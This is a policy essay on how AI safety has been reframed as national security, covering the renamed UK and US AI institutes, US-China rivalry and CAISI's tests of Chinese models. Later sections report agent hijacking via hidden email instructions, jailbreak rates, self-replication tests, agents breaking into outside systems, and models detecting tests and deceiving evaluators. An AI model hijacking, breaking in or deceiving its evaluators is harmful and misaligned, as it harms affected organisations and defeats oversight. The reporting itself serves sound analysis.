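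China faces a similar temptation to loosen regulation. Its 2023 draft rules on generative AI required every service to get a licence in advance, but the final version dropped this requirement, which might have slowed Chinese companies. Beijing kept its security assessments and political controls on content, which reportedly delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Chinese companies were therefore still regulated, contrary to what some American opponents of regulation imply.

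Abiri wants governments to stop assuming that oversight weakens a country, and to use different tools for different dangers: liability for platforms, international cooperation on biological risks, and controls on the most powerful systems before their release.

### Humanity or the nation

Scientists who call AI a danger to all of humanity and ask for urgent joint action are attempting what scholars call macrosecuritisation. The term comes from Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who in 2009 described how one great danger can organise many smaller security concerns beneath it. Macrosecuritisation presents humanity as what needs protection, rather than a nation, as is usual in ordinary securitisation.

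Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on their work, and on a 2023 study by Nathan Alexander Sears, to explain why such attempts often fail. No authority can act for humanity as a whole in the way that a government, with its armed forces and budget, can act for a nation. Nations also define themselves partly against other nations, but humanity has no outsider to strengthen its sense of identity. A global effort therefore needs the great powers to agree, and Sears found that earlier efforts failed mainly because these powers were rivals, each putting its own strength ahead of everyone's survival.

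Rivalry could also lead to a war between major powers. If one country seemed close to building AI that would give it a decisive advantage, another might attack its data centres before it finished, even if the first country saw its work as defensive.

National security does not always work against humanity, though. A government that fears terrorists may require AI developers to limit what their models reveal about biology, which makes people in other countries safer as well as its own citizens. When the United States makes its companies protect model weights from Chinese spies, terrorists will also find the weights harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice between protecting the nation and protecting humanity matters less than which threat a government has in mind and how it responds. A government worried about what AI can do may take steps that help everyone, while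 one worried mainly about a rival is more likely to race.

Rivalry is also much sharper in some fields than in others. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compares the setting, main characters and plot of the stories that the United States, China and the European Union tell about AI in 81 official documents from 2016 to mid-2023. In the American story, the United States must defend its leadership and military superiority against China. The Chinese documents focus more on economic development and on catching up with the United States. European officials also want influence, but give more space to fundamental rights, democracy and trust.

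Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found the greatest risk of confrontation in computing hardware and data, especially between the United States and China. All three powers compete hard for skilled people, but this is less likely to lead to confrontation. Confrontation is also less likely in research, where they depend on one another. On norms and standards, they compete, cooperate and sometimes try to isolate one another.

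Official documents are a better guide to how governments want to be seen than to what they plan in secret. China discusses military uses less in its public documents than the United States does, but its armed forces may be just as interested. The documents also stop in mid-2023, though the general pattern still held in November 2026, when the United States tightened its chip controls only days before the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

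Treating AI safety as a security matter need not turn a shared danger into a contest, because the United States and China can fight over chips and still exchange research on how to test a model. The risk is that officials will carry habits from the chip dispute into safety research, for instance by treating every Chinese engineer at a scientific meeting as a spy.

### What security language can win

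Supporters of the security framing reply that safety researchers need money, access to secret information and the attention of leaders, and that governments provide these most readily for national security. A researcher who warns of an attack on the power grid, for example, may be more likely to get a meeting than one who asks for help against a vague risk to humanity.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept part of this reply. They write that securitisation can concentrate resources and attention, and that it is easier to get one government to act than to begin with an international agreement. Their example is biological weapons. States gave up their programmes because they judged that this served their own security, and only later negotiated an international ban.

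Access to secret information matters because a company may not know which details would really help someone build a weapon, or which foreign groups are trying to get them. In their March 2025 submissions, OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasised working with the government on security. According to Abiri, their proposals included giving companies classified intelligence about threats and building the government's ability to assess powerful models quickly. The companies were thus using national security to argue for more testing as well as for lighter regulation.

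American policy offers more support for those who defend treating AI safety as a security matter. Biden used a national defence law to impose a reporting requirement on developers. Trump's June 2026 memorandum favours research on steering and correcting AI systems, which many safety researchers want for reasons that have little to do with China.

Treating AI safety as a security matter does not guarantee that safety rules will last. Biden's reporting requirement was based on national defence, but it ended after Trump returned to office. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that military secrecy, on top of company secrecy, makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a system is safe. Attention from security officials can also intensify the race to develop AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AI that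 could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

The defenders are probably right that security language brings in resources that safety researchers would struggle to get otherwise. Whether those resources make up for what the critics fear depends on how agencies spend them. If the security framing narrows what counts as harm, work on discrimination or unreliable medical models should shrink when a safety body becomes a security body, even if its total budget grows. Researchers could test this by looking at Britain's renamed institute.

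## What happened to safety work when it was renamed security

Britain and the United States provide a rough test of whether a security label narrows safety work. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CAISI's main tasks concern national security, although its name contains neither "safety" nor "security".

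### The British plan of 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised research on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early tests.

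| Area in 2023 | What the institute planned to test | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities, which can serve good or harmful ends | Help with cybercrime, biology and chemistry, disinformation and persuasion | Stayed, with a new team on criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts | Biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects, damage to democracy | Bias and freedom of speech left; research on persuasion continued |
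| System safety and security | Ways around a model's safeguards, poorly protected weights | Stayed |
| Loss of control | A model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene | Stayed |

Ministers put both safety and security within the institute's scope from the start but gave it limited powers. It was not a regulator, it would not declare any system safe, and it took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. By February 2024 it had two dozen researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024).

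The institute concentrated on the most advanced models, so a hospital's faulty dosing software was probably never within its remit. Bias is a fairer test of the renaming's effect, because the government had promised to work on it.

### What Peter Kyle changed

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". The same release said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. It would also work with the defence ministry's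 scientists.

Kyle's promise is consistent with dropping bias only if the institute had done little work on it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, supported that reading, saying it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus" on bias, which sounds like a change. But in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff "have always focussed on".

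The statement to Parliament is wrong about the 2023 plan, since one of the plan's four areas included biased outputs and discrimination. It may still be a fair account of how the researchers had spent their time. A count of the institute's projects before and after the renaming would show whether it is. Kyle also left it unclear whether the institute still worked on privacy and psychological harm, which were in the same area as bias.

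Outside experts objected at once. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He feared that neglecting such risks would turn the public against AI. His longer statement, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, also mentioned inequality, jobs and the environment. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

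Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. It funded research on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and it worked on "assurance", or ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. If the work had merely moved to another team, the public would have lost little.

That answer became weaker in July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up Kyle's old department. According to the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and the culture department took over responsibility for false information online. The fact sheet does not mention the work on fairness or show which minister is now responsible for it, though another team may have continued it.

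Research on jobs, one of Birtwistle's wider concerns, fared better. Britain now has a separate public body for it, the AI Economics Institute, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £23 million for the institute over three years.

### What the British institute studied afterwards

Some critics cared less about bias than about models that fail without any human attacker. On the day of the announcement, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared a focus on misuse to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that models might malfunction in power grids, financial markets or war. The group had some reason to worry, because every danger listed in the government's press release involved a person with bad intentions.

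Ten days later Kyle addressed this concern. In both the letter and the statement, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

The institute's research since then supports him. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes results from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published after the renaming. Leading models could complete cybersecurity tasks that normally require an expert with more than ten years' experience. On tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself without human help, models succeeded more than 60% of the time, although real-world replication remained unlikely. The government had listed self-replication under loss of control in 2023. In August 2026 the institute also reported on AI agents that took actions nobody had authorized.

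The institute also continued to publish research on persuasion. The 2023 plan had included persuasion both as a tool for attackers and as a harm to society. Researchers could therefore justify studying it as security work, since a hostile state might use a persuasive model. Research on bias in welfare or hiring decisions is harder to justify this way, because the harm usually doesn't come from a foreign enemy.

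The institute's funding has grown. *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, puts the government's 2025 commitment at £240 million and the annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.

The October budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). An AI agent that escapes its operators' control is a classic concern of safety researchers, and the British government now pays for the response as a security measure. In Britain, "security" therefore covers more than human attackers, contrary to earlier fears, at least for agents that break into computers. A model that quietly gives bad advice to thousands of people would be much harder to treat as a security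 matter.

The AI Now Institute, the American research group that employs Khlaaf and Myers West, objected to the partnership with defence scientists. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) argued that the government was turning its attention to military uses of AI, despite the security weaknesses AI Now's researchers have described in such systems. It is hard to judge how much this has changed the UK institute, because military research is often secret.

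Rost makes a broader criticism, rating six AI governance arrangements on a scale from strong to failing and giving the institute a "failing" mark for its ability to correct AI systems. Companies can refuse to show it their models, and it cannot block a release. But the rating is one person's judgment, and the weakness dates from the founding plan, long before the name changed. He addresses the renaming more directly when he argues that narrowing the institute's scope made it harder for the people AI affects, and the groups that represent them, to challenge its decisions.

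### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 under President Biden, as part of the standards body NIST. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models and collaborate on research. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presented the agreements as a step towards "safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all". The institute also drafted guidance to help developers find and reduce risks, and tested a model with its British counterpart before the model's release.

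Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that national security had long been an excuse for censorship and regulation. He then gave the centre mostly national security work. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that it would focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick also wanted it to oppose burdensome foreign rules on behalf of the United States.

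The word "demonstrable" could have excluded loss of control, which many officials in mid-2025 regarded as a distant possibility. That word is a poor reason to exclude the subject now, after the Hugging Face break-in.

Some supporters of AI safety welcomed the reform. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie published a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. A year later, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Tom's Hardware similarly judged that the core function of testing leading models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers had stayed largely the same.

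The centre expanded this testing in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, raising the number of partner companies from two to five. It had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which would help experts with secret knowledge of weapons to take part.

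The organisation became less stable. In April 2026 officials forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The White House reportedly worried about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, July 2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*, 2026).

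After President Trump's September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it remains the industry's main point of contact for government testing and helps companies write voluntary standards.

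Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the U.S. centre still had no permanent director in November and that several staff had left. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The centre still releases some information. NIST has announced CAISSI's guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. The document must date from after the September order because it uses the term "Super Intelligence". Such guidance can help developers, but the public cannot learn from it how a particular model behaved in a test.

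Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the claim needs some caution. Critics fear that political advisers could soften the centre's findings to please technology companies. Supporters think access to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

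Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that the Trump administration treats decisions about model safety as security matters that need secrecy and presidential discretion, and that this pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. He noted that Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

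Toh's explanation is plausible, but security work does not have to be this secret. The British institute also tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, works with defence and intelligence bodies, and still publishes research. The American centre's silence may be due as much to its lack of money and the absence of a permanent leader as to its subject.

### Summits and the network of institutes

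The international summits that Britain began in 2023 also dropped "safety" from their title. Paris hosted an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and Delhi an AI Impact Summit in 2026. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat the titles and both renamings as signs of a retreat from checking models for catastrophic risks before release, though they acknowledge that each change had its own cause.

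They also note that outside testing of models' behaviour has grown, including at the British institute. They worry that such testing cannot rule out a hidden aim, because a model that conceals one during a test behaves just like a model that has none. More testing could therefore leave one of the most serious safety questions open, whether the work is called safety or security.

The summit names "Action" and "Impact" suggest that governments wanted to talk more about using AI and less about its dangers, not that they had turned to security. In Paris, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement. The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national safety. Britain renamed the institute later that week. If the complaint was sincere, British ministers wanted more discussion of danger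 at the summit because they were interested in security.

In Seoul in May 2024, governments formed a network of their AI safety institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco that November. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name describes the network's methods but not their purpose, and omitting "safety" may make membership easier for governments that dislike the word. The network has continued its technical work, publishing a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems.

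American and British specialists still work together. NIST lists a joint project by the American and British bodies under the names they took in 2025. In October 2026, the British AI minister said that the institute was testing the latest models following work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Rost thinks that the network has weakened because the United States withdrew from commitments to test models jointly, which may be true of the group as a whole.

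### Other explanations for the changes

Both countries had changed governments before they renamed their institutes. Labour ministers had reasons to narrow the British institute's remit that had little to do with security. They wanted economic growth from AI, and they announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the new name. They may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration over bias and free speech, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. In the United States, the advisers who wanted diversity and inclusion removed from NIST's risk guidance would probably have opposed work on bias whatever the institute was called.

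New capabilities and incidents further complicate the comparison. Britain announced the extra £120 million two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also mentions an OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website. The institute might have received the same money if it had kept "safety" in its name. The new name also didn't create the gap between British and American spending, since the British government already claimed in 2023 to be investing more in the safety of advanced AI than any other country.

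The British reorganisation of July 2026 will make later comparisons harder, because if the AI Security Institute publishes less in 2027, the move to the Cabinet Office could be the reason. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving the department's responsibilities would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus.

Ministers could change the remit easily because neither institute had a firm basis in law. A ministerial decision created the British institute, so Kyle could drop bias from its remit without a vote in Parliament. The American centre also lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, although some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it. A law that listed both discrimination and loss of control among an institute's duties would require a future minister to ask legislators before abandoning either.

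## Whether trustworthiness is measured or follows allegiance

The American centre that replaced the AI Safety Institute also tests Chinese models and publishes the results, which officials have used to argue against relying on foreign AI. When a government calls an AI system trustworthy, it may be reporting a test result or only describing whose system it is. One way to tell is to ask whether officials would change their verdict if the American and Chinese results were swapped.

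### What the American centre tested

In September 2025 the centre (then called CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 sets of tasks, some public and some that the centre built privately with universities and federal agencies.

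The largest differences were in security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. In jailbreaking, a user rewords a forbidden request so that the model will answer it. With one common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

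The centre also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. The test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did, but the rates were fairly low. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

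Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The centre had tested models from one Chinese company, so its results were not evidence about French or Korean models. Lutnick was therefore presenting a judgement about allegiance as a finding.

The centre examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) the following spring. Two more evaluations followed in July: CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and one conducted jointly with the British institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

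| Published | Model | What the testers measured | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Abilities, political content | Agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Abilities, cost | About eight months behind the leading American models; cheaper than a comparable one on five of seven tests |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Abilities, hijacking, safeguards | Withstood every publicly known hijacking attack tried; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |
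| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber abilities, refusals | Reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models; did not refuse to help |

The GLM-5.2 results are the best evidence that the centre measures something real. The centre tried 31 known attacks on the model, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. It then used software to invent new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

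Less than a year after the DeepSeek evaluation, another Chinese company had largely overcome the vulnerability to hijacking, and the US government published that result. The vulnerability is therefore a fault of particular models, not of Chinese AI in general.

### Objections to the design

Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, attacked the 2025 evaluation in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He complained that the centre had used secret tests and had looked for Chinese bias but not American bias, and he said it had found no spyware or hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's models. He also complained that it had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, although the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. Hartford has a stake in the dispute because he makes models without the usual safeguards.

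There is a good reason to keep tests secret, since developers who can see the questions can train a model to answer them. V4 Pro was roughly level with American models that were two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on the centre's tests, two of which were closed to the public. The centre had also chosen its tests before seeing the results. Still, outsiders such as Chinese engineers cannot check a score from a test they have never seen, so they have to trust the American tester.

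A more technical problem is that safeguard tests can treat American and Chinese models differently. A company that runs its own model can add filters that block dangerous requests before the model sees them or stop dangerous answers afterwards. When CAISI measured safeguards in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, it tested American models with these filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own computers without adding any. CAISI explained that this matched what a user would get by downloading the Chinese model, and warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. The comparison is therefore useful to an American firm choosing between American and Chinese models, but it is a poor measure of how careful each developer is.

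Small differences in the set-up can also change a score. In the centre's assessment of 8 July, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9 points, on a public test of building cyberattacks. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24% on the same test. A difference of about three points would not change anyone's opinion of the model, but it might matter a great deal to two governments arguing over a threshold.

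The choice of what to publish may matter more than any of this. The centre has tested many American models, including unreleased ones, but all five of these published evaluations were of Chinese models, as the White House's AI Action Plan had requested. Readers learn about the faults of Chinese models in detail and see American models mainly as the standard of comparison. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to White House officials, citing reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. He noted that an executive order that month had created a classified process for testing cyber abilities, and asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared after his letter.

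### Which measures would apply to any developer

Resistance to hijacking is a fair test of any developer's model. A bank in São Paulo wants its AI agent to ignore instructions hidden in emails, whoever made the model. Reliability is also a fair test, and NIST treats it as a necessary condition for every other part of trustworthiness.

How often a model refuses dangerous requests is also a general measure, but a higher score is not always better. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* quotes the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which warned after the Hugging Face break-in that guardrails that stop attackers can also keep defenders from investigating an attack.

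The centre's measure of political content seems tied to the rival, because it counted only the claims of the Chinese Communist Party. Other researchers have applied similar tests more widely, and American models did not do especially well. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked older American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. The researchers found Chinese state media in a widely used set of training data, which would explain the effect without any plot by Beijing.

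Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models, nearly all of them American, by asking them to criticize various governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers about Xi but wrote all five about Trump, and that two of the ten models refused no requests. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that a group of chatbots, only one of them Chinese, repeated false pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

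A test of how models treat every government would therefore be a general measure and would catch faults that the centre's version misses. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) put the same 1,200 questions to a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model in three written forms, but they looked only for Chinese propaganda and hostility to the United States, so their test would have missed flattery of the US government.

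Tests of censorship can also produce conflicting results. The centre found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but fairly open in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three other Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts, gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Different models and questions could explain the conflict, and neither result can be generalised to all Chinese AI.

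Access to users' data depends on the law as well as the model. In an August 2025 letter, U.S. senators repeated American officials' allegation that DeepSeek shares user information with Beijing's surveillance system. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services, so someone who types secrets into DeepSeek's app has reason to worry. But as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains, anyone can run an open model outside the developer's app. A company that does so on its own computers need not send DeepSeek anything. Europeans have a similar worry about the United States, whose CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. A fair measure would be based on which governments can obtain the data under each arrangement.

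### The argument for judging by origin

In a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that trustworthiness follows allegiance. The chairmen write that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei equipment, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, even after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The committees say models would be harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products.

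This is a serious argument, because a buyer who waits for proof of sabotage may wait until the product is widely used. Beijing could also put pressure on a developer after a model had passed its tests. But not every danger in the report involves loyalty. Hackers who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. Criminals can do the same with any capable open model that has weak safeguards, including an American one.

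Others would give tests more weight. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argues against both banning advanced Chinese models and ignoring their risks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. In Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), the Chinese editors who translated the think tank's report called it a product of adversarial thinking and said such alleged threats are used to lobby for suppressing China. If Chinese readers generally share that view, even an accurate American test will not persuade many of them.

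### "Secure and controllable" technology in China

Beijing has mixed testing and allegiance for longer than Washington. Since about 2014, Chinese regulators have called for "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) technology, and the National Security Law of 2015 applies the phrase to core network technology, important infrastructure and data. In late 2014 the banking regulator issued rules that would have made suppliers to Chinese banks hand over their source code. Reading a supplier's code is a real test, though the regulator may also have had other aims. The regulator suspended the rules in 2015 after foreign companies and governments objected.

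Procurement lists depend more on origin. In December 2023 a state evaluation body published a list of 18 "secure and reliable" processors for government computers, all from Chinese companies. The Financial Times later reported that the evaluators gave great weight to how much of a processor's design and production took place in China, so an American one would have struggled to pass, however well it worked.

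Since August 2023, China has required companies whose public generative AI services could influence opinion to assess the services' security and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Technical guidance from February 2024 listed 31 risks, first violations of "core socialist values", then discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to individuals and unreliability in specialised uses. Companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable.

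The guidance also required a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. This is good test design, since a model that refused everything would fail. The political part, however, is almost the reverse of the American test. A model that repeats the Party's account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square may pass the Chinese test but lose marks on the American one.

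Under the same guidance, companies building on someone else's model were to use a registered one, which in practice meant a Chinese one. American companies have also kept themselves out of the Chinese market. OpenAI, for example, blocked access to its API from China in 2024.

Large Chinese developers publish few safety test results for their models. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) relays a Reuters report on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 model releases by nine such developers. The researchers found published safety results for 31 releases, or 3.6%, and only nine sets of results were available by the time of release. They stressed that companies may have run tests without publishing them, but a foreign government cannot rely on results it hasn't seen.

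### Trustworthy AI as a European mark

The European Union has made trustworthiness part of its brand. In 2018 the European Commission published a plan for AI "made in Europe", and in 2019 its expert group published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. European leaders hoped that companies unable to match American spending or Chinese scale could compete on trust. Used this way, the label "trustworthy" applies to European products before anyone has tested them.

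European law is more even-handed. The EU's AI Act, which aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, applies to any company that sells an AI system in Europe, wherever the company is based. A high-risk system from China or France can carry the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods, only if it meets the same requirements. The mark is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it may appear, however, because developers of many high-risk systems check their own compliance.

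Italy's data protection authority has applied the same law to American and Chinese companies, regardless of allegiance. It ordered a temporary stop to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 and blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, both times over the handling of personal data. Neither decision showed that the underlying model was unsafe.

### American agents that broke into outside systems

OpenAI, an American company, had agreed to let the US government test its models. Its allegiance did not prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face or one of its models from hacking a government website in Australia, an American ally.

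These cases show that allegiance is a poor substitute for testing how an agent behaves. A loyal developer may unintentionally build an agent that harms its own country or its allies. The cases do not show that Chinese agents are safer, because Chinese developers publish few safety results and similar break-ins could have gone unreported. A company that discloses its failures gives outsiders a reason to trust it, regardless of its nationality.

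### What a test accepted by both sides would need

The two governments would first have to agree on what to test. Hijacking, reliability and help with biological weapons are good candidates, because neither government wants failures there. The governments could leave out political content or test it for every government, including their own. To prevent cheating, each side could contribute sealed questions and publish them after use, except any that would help someone build a weapon.

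Testers would also need equal access to every model. They could use each model through its developer's ordinary service, with all filters on, or test them all without filters, but mixing the two would invite complaints. Anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models, while the best American ones are closed, so the American companies would have to open their systems to outside inspectors. They would have reason to refuse, since the US government tells them to guard their models against theft.

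Someone outside both governments would have to run the test. The British institute is skilled but works closely with Washington, and WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai. Singapore is a more plausible host. Seth and Sankarapu compared seven national and international approaches to AI governance and judged that the claims made for Singapore's testing scheme came closest to what outsiders can check, though they rated the scheme only partly adequate.

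Finally, the evaluator would have to fix its methods in advance, publish them and report every result, including those that embarrass either government. The American process is classified and the Chinese tests are unpublished, so neither meets these conditions.

Even such a test could not establish everything governments want to know. Seth and Sankarapu think that observing a model's behaviour is enough to measure bias, robustness or the presence of a dangerous ability. But it cannot rule out a hidden aim, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. According to Arab48, the September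 2026 edition of Chinese officials' safety framework warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide their abilities.

Examining a model's internal activity may help evaluators detect deception. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, researchers did this with simple statistical tools and caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such tests require the model's weights, which outside evaluators of closed models seldom get. Foreign researchers can therefore examine an open Chinese model in ways that Chinese researchers cannot examine Claude or GPT. But the methods are immature, and those that detect known kinds of deception may miss unknown ones.

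When tests can't establish whether a model is trustworthy, governments judge it by what they think of its developer. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". A Chinese official could say the same of American models and cite the alleged backdoor in Claude.

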